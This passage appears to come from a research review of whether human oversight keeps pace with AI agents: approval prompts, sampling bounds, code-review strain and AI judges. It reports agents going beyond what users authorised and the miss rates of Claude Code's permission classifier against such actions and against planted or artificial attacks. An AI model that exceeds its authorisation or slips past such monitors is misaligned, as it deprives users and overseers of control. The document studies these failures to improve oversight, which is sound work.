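| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
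| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who had written rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they had put off most of the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yet people reported a strong sense of control whichever method they used.

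The difference between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between writing rules and the model's referrals did not. Yan later added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 people in the group. The experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but this is a guess.

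Not every approval was a mistake, since a traveller may be glad of an airport lounge he didn't ask for. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which could hardly do harm. Excluding that call, participants refused 68% of the unrequested actions. But they also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant should handle some of these actions. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" for an action, then set an "ask" rule, and was later prompted about it. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

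Yan's participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, even though they were not programmers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, so nobody had to interpret a command. Unrequested actions were also common (7 in 18), and participants who approved everything finished in less than two and a half minutes. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command in the middle of other work. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most, but plain descriptions are the easiest for a developer to copy.

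The experiment also shows a weakness in systems that refer difficult cases to a person. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, the best it could have done, and they approved 46% of them. If a person can overrule a warning, the protection depends on that person answering correctly. Claude Code's auto mode usually avoids this problem by blocking an action and letting the agent look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval, so the user has to decide in the sessions where the classifier has blocked the most actions.

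### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's data from February 2026 showed that experienced Claude Code users had moved from approving each action towards watching and interrupting. Anthropic describes this as trust building gradually, but notes that some users may have changed the default setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product.

Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, an increase of about four fifths, but experienced users still let more than 90% of turns pass without interrupting. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in its headline that they "don't intervene much more often".

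Users who watch an agent work can see where its steps are leading, but only while they pay attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, but 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% said they watch less closely once it has proved reliable. Users who watch may therefore grow less attentive, just as users who approve actions do. Anthropic's study with planted commands tested only approval, so it did not measure how often users who watch catch such commands.

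The people in the February data also started with approval prompts and had hundreds of sessions to learn what the agent usually does. With auto mode as the default, new users may get little of that practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the computers that run a live service. That review may be harder for someone who has rarely had to read a command.

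## Whether human checking keeps up with the pace of application development

Human reviewers can fall behind when more people use a company's AI applications, when the company launches more of them, or when it changes each one more often. Growth in use is the easiest to handle if reviewers only want to know how often a system departs from its intended behaviour, but it is much harder if they have to approve every output.

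### What a clean sample shows

Suppose staff read 3,000 randomly chosen interactions with an application and find no fault. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) This is the 95% upper bound on the fault rate, since any higher rate would produce a sample with no faults less than 5% of the time. In 100 million interactions, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 100,000 faults.

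The total number of interactions does not appear in the formula. If use grows from a million interactions to 100 million, 3,000 random reviews give the same bound as before, provided that staff draw them from current use. New applications and new versions are different, because the same 3,000 reviews then have to answer many separate questions:

| Where the 3,000 reviews go | Reviews for each | Upper bound on each fault rate |
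|---|---|---|
| One application, 1 million interactions | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One application, 100 million interactions | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50 applications | 60 | about 5% |
| One application with a new version every week for a year | about 58 | about 5% |

Pooling the 50 samples does not solve this problem. If reviewers find no faults in all 3,000 reviews, the average fault rate across 50 equally busy applications is probably below 0.1%. But one application could fail 5% of the time while the other 49 never fail, and the average would still be 0.1%. The chance that reviewers would find no faults in 60 reviews of that application is 0.95⁶⁰, or nearly 5%.

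The last row of the table is pessimistic because it counts every version as a completely new system. Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so earlier reviews keep some of their value, but nobody knows in advance which behaviour an update has changed.

To bring the bound back to 0.1% for each of the 50 applications, staff would have to read 150,000 interactions. At two minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three people working full time for a year. If every application changed monthly and the staff started afresh each time, the company would need more than 30 reviewers. (The two minutes are invented, and a long agent session would take far longer to read.)

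All these bounds assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, 3,000 clean reviews support a bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

Growth can also bring new kinds of use. A support assistant that works well for British customers may do worse when the company offers it in Spain, and reviews of British conversations would not show this. If there were few Spanish customers, the average quality across all conversations might hardly change.

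### What practitioners find hard

NIST's workshops give some idea of how organisations experience this. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues combined what the participants said with the 87 papers they reviewed.

They list the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring during rapid rollouts as a separate barrier. It arises when a system gains new users or expands to new places, and people have to fit into a process that is growing faster than their capacity. Participants asked how human labelling of outputs should work alongside AI judges under this pressure, but did not agree on an answer.

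Change also comes from outside the organisation. One participant described the challenge of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and of making sure that a new feature complies with policy and can be monitored before anyone uses it. A company may therefore have to check an application it didn't decide to launch, because a supplier has added an AI agent to software that its staff already use.

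Checking a fiftieth application may take nearly as much work as checking the first. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on the use case. One participant complained that each application generates metrics by its own logic, which makes it hard to build a common monitoring platform. A reviewer who knows what a good insurance letter looks like also can't immediately judge an assistant that schedules hospital appointments.

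Participants mentioned the extra cost of keeping a human in the loop and the difficulty of hiring qualified experts or training existing staff. Long agent tasks were a particular concern. Some thought organisations would avoid monitoring unless it became cheaper or they became willing to pay more. Competition makes monitoring less likely, since companies gain customers by releasing quickly, and one participant said customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

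These findings are experts' opinions. Nobody at the workshops measured what share of applications or outputs any organisation checks, and participants naturally focused on gaps and barriers because they were invited to discuss them. The findings explain why human checking might fall behind, but not how far behind it is.

### How many released agents have published evaluations

Public records give a rough measure of how well documentation has kept up with new agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what was publicly known at the end of 2025 about 30 prominent general-purpose agents. Of these, 24 were released or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

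Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty.

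An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing published. The developer may have tested the agent thoroughly and kept the results private. The researchers asked every company to correct its entries, but only four gave substantive comments. A system card mostly describes tests done before release, so it doesn't show that people are checking the agent now.

Business platforms that let customers build their own agents had the largest gaps, lacking 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat products. These agents are also the hardest to count. Staufer and colleagues count each platform once, but every customer who writes instructions and connects tools creates a separate application in practice. The platform company can't foresee all these uses, and its customers have no way to inspect the underlying model. If a thousand customers each build an agent, a safety evaluation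 of the platform would not test any of their instructions or tools.

Nearly all the agents rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), which helps somewhat. Faults that come from the model are likely to appear in many applications, so evidence about them can be shared. If 3,000 reviews are spread over 50 applications, each application can therefore benefit from more than its own 60. Faults that come from an application's own tools, data or instructions are not shared in this way, and a general check of the model does not show whether an application follows the policy of the organisation that deployed it.

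### How teams check the agents they run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and an online survey of people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The interviews covered 20 teams, and 86 of the 306 survey responses concerned agents in production or in a pilot phase. Some of these agents served hundreds of people a day and others more than a million.

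When asked how they evaluate their agents, 74% of respondents said people check the outputs, 52% said they use AI judges, and 39% said they use both. Only 31 people answered, so the 74% represents 23 agents, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed measures of how common a practice is. The sample also probably favours careful teams, because it came from professional networks and events for people who build agents, and excluded agents that never reached a pilot.

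The 74% figure means that people help check most of these agents, but it doesn't measure how many outputs they read. A team whose experts approve every recommendation could give the same answer as a team that looks at ten conversations a month. The checkers also range from experts to ordinary users.

The interviews show how some teams use limited human attention more efficiently. In two cases, an AI judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts received the low-confidence responses along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, the experts would have no way to find faults in high-confidence responses.

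Many teams also limited what their agents did on their own. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Some agents could only read data and write reports, leaving an engineer to make any change. Human checking can keep up with such systems because their builders deliberately gave up some capability. These figures date from 2025, and a company that later lets its agents run for hours will lose this protection and need another.

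Frequent changes were a problem even for these cautious teams. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Without a benchmark to rerun overnight when the model changes, a team has to ask its experts and users to judge the new version again, and some faults take a long time to show. Feedback on an agent that handles insurance approvals, for instance, may come only after money has been lost or a patient has waited too long.

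New models also broke agents that had worked well with old ones, because the instructions and tests had been fitted to the old model's behavior. One team therefore kept older models running alongside the new ones. Earlier reviews then stay useful for as long as the supplier offers the old model, but the team has more versions to maintain.

### When every change needs a reviewer

Checking a random sample of outputs can estimate the fault rate, but it cannot stop faults in outputs that nobody checked. If an organisation expects a person to approve every output, the work of reviewing grows with the number of outputs. Software companies are the best place to observe this, because they keep detailed records of who reviewed what.

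*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

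Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Review changed a great deal over the period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
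| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total volume of pull requests grew faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

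The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. Volume then rose to 310, and about 99 of those (32%) had none. The number without human review therefore rose roughly ninefold, even though people were reviewing more pull requests than before.

The company kept up mainly by letting work bypass its human reviewers, who did not become much faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that drew a written comment from a person took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

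### What steady merge and revert rates mean

Despite this, He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The missing human reviews might therefore seem to have had little effect.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion because reviewers decide what gets merged. A company whose reviewers approved everything without reading it would have a high merge rate. As He and colleagues also point out, the rate no longer measures the same thing once review becomes more lenient or more automated.

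Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review. If the company had started merging many obviously broken changes, its developers would have had to revert many of them. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and a security hole or confusing code can go unnoticed for years. Developers may also fix a small fault without reverting the whole change. With three times as many changes, even a steady share of reverted changes means about three times as many reverts.

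The researchers therefore also looked for bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code within seven days of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. People who used AI were doing more work overall, and the small remaining difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

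This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It leaves open whether the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, whether the skipped reviews had been of little use, or whether unnoticed faults are building up. He and colleagues had no records of defects or service failures that might have settled these questions. They also studied a single company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and strong encouragement to use them.

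### Review in open-source projects

Public software projects show a similar but less uniform strain. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

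Human review kept up much less well with accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. Among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the share of work that a person reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout. These accounts were selected by volume, so some may have used older kinds of automation.

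Even where people still reviewed changes, they commented less per line of code. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. The fall is roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on far more code. It could also be because the newer code is wordier or has less for reviewers to criticize.

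The evidence from other studies is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people, though agents' pull requests were also merged faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month. So reviewers don't seem to approve changes without careful checking just because AI wrote them, and the strain on reviewers comes mostly from the number of changes.

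Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test whether people at AI developers understand the work they are responsible for. The auditors would pick a sample of projects and ask those responsible for each one to explain the work without help from AI. If they couldn't, the developer would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. This check would complement safety assessments and help to show whether human review of AI-written code is adequate.

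Relatively few random audits would reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If staff fail to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method would often miss a single project that nobody understands. No AI developer has tried it yet, and it requires auditors who know the field as well as the people they question.

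### Fast release also allows fast correction

A developer who releases new versions every day can correct a fault within a day of finding it, as OpenAI nearly did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. If frequent releases fix faults faster than they introduce them, human checking before release may not need to keep pace with development.

The average number of uncorrected faults in a system equals the number introduced each month multiplied by the number of months each one lasts. Suppose a developer introduces one fault a month, takes half a month to notice it, and needs another half month to get the correction to users. The system then has one uncorrected fault on average (1 × 1). Suppose the developer moves to daily releases, so that corrections reach users almost at once. If the total amount of change stays the same but arrives in smaller pieces, the average falls to half a fault (1 × 0.5).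 If the faster pace triples the number of faults, it rises to one and a half (3 × 0.5). (These numbers are invented.)

Daily releases let developers deliver a correction sooner, but not necessarily notice the fault sooner. They help most when a developer makes the same changes in smaller steps. At the company that aimed to double output, the number of pull requests doubled and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers there were changing much more code.

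Anthropic made three faulty changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. On 4 March it lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting a long time for answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. A change on 26 March introduced a bug in how Claude Code stored data for reuse, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic instructed the model to be less wordy, which made its code worse, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

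The three faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. A company that updated its product twice a year could hardly have corrected the last one so quickly. Users' complaints also mattered, because at first neither Anthropic's tests nor its own staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

But frequent changes also made the complaints harder to interpret. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March and had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different group of users on its own schedule, so people described very different symptoms. From 26 March to 7 April, two of the faults were present at once. A developer can usually guess what caused a wave of complaints after making one change and waiting, but has to investigate after making several.

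Fast correction also can't undo irreversible harm, so releasing first and correcting later is easier to justify for flaws in a chatbot's tone than for errors by an agent that can move money. Even when the harm is slight, the correction produces a new version that someone has to check.

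## Whether AI evaluators can extend human judgement

An AI judge can read every output of a system, which a team of reviewers usually can't. About half of the agent builders in Pan and colleagues' survey already used one. How far an organisation can rely on a judge's verdicts depends on whether anyone knows how often they are wrong.

### From written criteria to a verdict

Meta's business agents answer customers' questions on behalf of merchants. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how the company built AI judges to score whole conversations. Staff first defined success as the agent completing every valid task the customer brought. They also separated failures by who can fix them. For example, Meta can improve the model if the agent misstates delivery times it was given, but can only ask the merchant for times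 that were never supplied.

Meta runs separate judges that each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the merchant's procedure, rather than asking one model for an overall verdict. All the judges use the same stored copy of the merchant's information, and fixed logical rules combine their answers. Staff can see which answer led to a verdict and change how a verdict is defined without altering the judges.

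The drawback is that small errors add up. Suppose any of ten judges can mark a conversation as a failure, and each wrongly objects to 2% of good conversations. If their errors are independent, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of good conversations count as failures. (These numbers are invented.)

### Finding out how often a judge is wrong

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which only the AI judge scores a large set of outputs, while people also label a smaller "calibration set" that the judge has scored.

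*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, compared two AI judges with a human. The judges scored 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict. The agreements needed checking because two judges can agree and both be wrong. After the results were weighted for how common agreement was, one judge matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and the other on 90.0%. Despite these similar rates, the first tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while the second tended to accept answers that the human rejected.

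A single accuracy figure can also hide a judge that is nearly useless for noticing change. Let *s* be the share of good outputs that a judge accepts, *f* the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and *θ* the true share of good outputs. The share it accepts overall is

q = sθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good outputs (*s*) and 60% of bad ones (*f*). When 90% of outputs are good, its verdicts are right 89.5% of the time, and it accepts 91.5% of outputs. If the share of good outputs then falls by 10 points to 80%, the share it accepts falls by only 3.5 points to 88%. Staff who track the acceptance rate would therefore underestimate the decline, because the rate changes by only *s − f*, here 0.35, times the change in the share of good outputs.

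Luo and Gao's main measure is this gap, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Meta had used its judges for over a year before anyone measured the gap against audited labels from live conversations. For failures of the model, it was −0.022. Measures of the separate components had looked acceptable, and people working alongside the judges had made up for their errors. Three audits later, the gap had risen to 0.550.

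Other organisations may have the same problem without knowing it. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat an AI judge's verdicts as true or apply only rough corrections.

The formula above lets staff correct the acceptance rate, but they need human labels to estimate *s* and *f*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of labels this takes with the number needed when people check a random sample of answers directly. Eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For the same precision, using the AI judge required fewer human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on a text-only test, and in none on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, yet correcting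 for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. These comparisons favoured the AI judges, because they left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate on.

An organisation that only wants to know its overall fault rate may therefore do better with a random sample and no AI judge. But a random sample of 3,000 conversations doesn't show which of the other million a person should read.

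### Choosing the cases that people see

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) proposed having a cheap AI judge decide the cases in which it is confident and pass the rest to a stronger one. Developers set the confidence threshold so that the verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. That rate may not hold if new cases differ from those used to set the threshold. An organisation can also make a person the final judge in the chain.

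Models are often confident and wrong. On the test with images, all eight models in Choi and colleagues' study were overconfident on average, the worst by almost 60 percentage points. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and reports low confidence in 1,000 of them, and that 20% of those are wrong, compared with 3% of the other 9,000. Staff who read only the low-confidence answers would see 200 wrong ones and miss 270.

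A random sample of the confident answers, which two of Pan and colleagues' teams added, would reveal this. If staff read 300 and find 9 wrong, they can estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group by its size:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3% = 4.7%

Choi and colleagues show that such an estimate is right on average even when a model's confidence is badly off, because the confidence is only used to sort answers into groups. However, the size of the error depends on how staff divide their labelling among the groups. With 200 human labels, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger groups got more.

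### Combining a judge with human reviewers

At Meta, an AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's label. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Meta's best annotators audit a sample of these decisions.

Luo and Gao compared this combined review with the judge alone and with the human reviewers alone in judging whether the agent had completed the customer's task. Precision is the share of conversations marked as completed in which the agent had completed the task. Recall is the share of conversations with a completed task that the review marked as completed.

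| | Judge only | Human only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-A: precision | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
| Agent-A: recall | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Agent-A: accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent-B: precision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| Agent-B: recall | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent-B: accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

For Agent-A, the judge missed nearly half of the completed tasks, while the reviewers often marked a task as completed when it wasn't. Since the judge and the reviewers tended to make different mistakes, their disagreements helped identify cases worth rechecking.

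The combined review scored highest on every measure, but Luo and Gao report no confidence intervals or significance tests and say the figures don't establish that it is better. The percentages for Agent-A exactly match a sample of 78 conversations with 26 completed tasks. If that was the sample, the combined review was correct on 64 conversations and the judge on 59. Even if the combined review corrected five of the judge's verdicts and introduced no errors, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). In the same sample, marking every task as not completed would have been correct 66.7% of the time, only slightly less often than the human reviewers were.

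The combined review's lead over the reviewers alone is larger, but some of it may come from the extra, more skilled person who settles disagreements. A fairer test would compare the combined review with two ordinary reviewers and the same skilled person. The answers treated as correct also came from people, and experts revised some of them along the way.

Keeping judges accurate took continuous work. Judges and reviewers both improved over four and a half months of audits, then levelled off for the next ten weeks, and on one measure the judge lost about two fifths of its gain. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the audit. Luo and Gao say this means the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers were perfect.

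### Faults that the user pointed out

Combining an AI judge with a human reviewer helps when they make different mistakes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found cases where an AI judge failed to recognise a correction that a user's complaint had made possible.

They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from a strong model. A second model wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, each with a different kind of fault: it swapped a cause with its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. The same model also wrote a short complaint, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the fault.

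A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the exercise with 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained. These are the shares of faults that the revisions fixed, according to an AI judge that could see the complaint:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
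| Planted faults, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

(The same paper's detailed results give 49.2% and 80.8% for the smaller model on planted faults.) Telling the models only that the answer was wrong also raised the rate, by about 3 points for the larger model and about 10 for the smaller one.

Next, the AI judge compared the two revisions side by side without seeing the complaint. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge should always have preferred that revision. For planted faults, it did so in 80.8% of those cases for the smaller model but only 54.6% for the larger one. In real conversations, the rates were 54% and 34%.

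When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that was almost identical except for a planted fault, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But two revisions differ in many ways, and the researchers found that revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic improvements. They think the judge gave too much weight to style.

The figures for real conversations are much less reliable than those for planted faults, because an AI judge had also decided which revisions fixed the fault. The researchers checked its decisions against human labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

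κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance was 0.81 for planted faults and 0.24 for real conversations. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, these values correspond to agreement on about 90% and 62% of cases. So in many of the real conversations where only one revision had supposedly fixed the fault, the other may have fixed it too, or neither may have. The judge was therefore not necessarily wrong to prefer the revision made without feedback, and the 34% and 54% can't be read as its accuracy.

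The planted faults are better evidence, but some of those cases may also be wrongly included. If the AI judge wrongly failed 3% of the good revisions that the larger model made without feedback, that would add about 50 cases to a group of only 205. It is therefore plausible that AI judges often overlook such corrections, but this is less certain than the finding that feedback helps models make them.

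If it is right, it weakens some evidence against learning from users, including Liu and colleagues' results on difficult requests, which AI judges scored.

In a small trial, Don-Yehiya and colleagues hired people to make the comparisons, but found the task too hard because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. It may be better to show the AI judge the user's complaint. When the judge had the complaint, its decisions on planted faults agreed well with human labels. The judge would also need the deploying organisation's policy, or it might accept a student's complaint that the algebra tutor gave only a hint.

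### When judges make the same mistakes

In another test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the larger of the two revising models judge the smaller one's work. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for faults it had been able to fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for faults it had fixed only with feedback. A model seems to be worse at judging problems it can't solve by itself. If an organisation uses similar models to do the work and to check it, the check will probably be least reliable where the work is most likely to be wrong.

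Adding more AI judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same examples. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges built from five freely available models, the correlation was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

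*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent judges, and that the best single judge did better than the whole panel. Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent but didn't produce the most accurate vote on that test.

Passing doubtful cases to another AI judge helps little when the judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this approach with two cheap judging models, which return only probabilities, and several language models that reason before they answer. When one of the cheap models was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing cases on saved money, but even with the best possible confidence thresholds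 it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

Some of these shared errors may come from different marking conventions. On criteria with a graded scale, most of the AI judges gave lower marks than people did, possibly because they applied the written scale more strictly. Staff can correct a consistent difference like this once they have human labels to compare, but errors that arise because the judges all lack the same knowledge are harder to correct.

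### Judging whether an agent has permission

An evaluator of an agent's actions often has to judge whether the user agreed to them. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it with a bad argument.

It works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check then examines what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised:

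| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the slower check reduces needless blocks from 850 to 40, but the classifier then misses more of the actions it should stop. It missed about nine of the 52 in the sample (17%), so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it excludes any unauthorised actions that nobody noticed.

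In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user, for example because the user had made a general request or had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to correct this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

In August Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks created by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for real use, so it doesn't replace the earlier 17%. The 89% block rate from the study with planted commands doesn't replace it either. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, although the published figures come from coding.

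AI models can judge well whether an action is permitted when someone has written the permission down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented the same action with different records of who had authorised it. A refund might be allowed while an employee's authority was in force and forbidden after a manager withdrew it. Of eight AI set-ups, two made no mistakes on 160 test cases, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

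In another test, models decided whether to approve 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. The best model wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the wrong approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had approved.

A high block rate can also be misleading. In one format, a smaller model failed to give a usable decision in about three quarters of cases, and each failure blocked the action. The model would have looked like an excellent reviewer if judged only by how many forbidden actions went ahead.

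The best models did well because the records contained the answer. In an ordinary coding session, the user may never have said whether "clean up" includes deleting old work, and a better classifier can't find consent that the user didn't give. Only the user can decide, though Yan's experiment shows that people often approve actions they didn't request when a model refers those actions to them.

### What people still have to judge

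People have to decide what the system should do. An AI judge can apply a merchant's refund policy to a million conversations, but someone has to write the policy and settle the cases it doesn't cover. Luo and Gao found that some disagreements between judges and reviewers came from unclear guidelines, and neither could resolve these disagreements by judging more carefully.

People also have to keep checking the judge. Luo and Gao recommend remeasuring its error rates whenever the product, its users, the guidelines or the underlying model changes. This brings back some of the work the judge was supposed to save, especially for a company with many applications.

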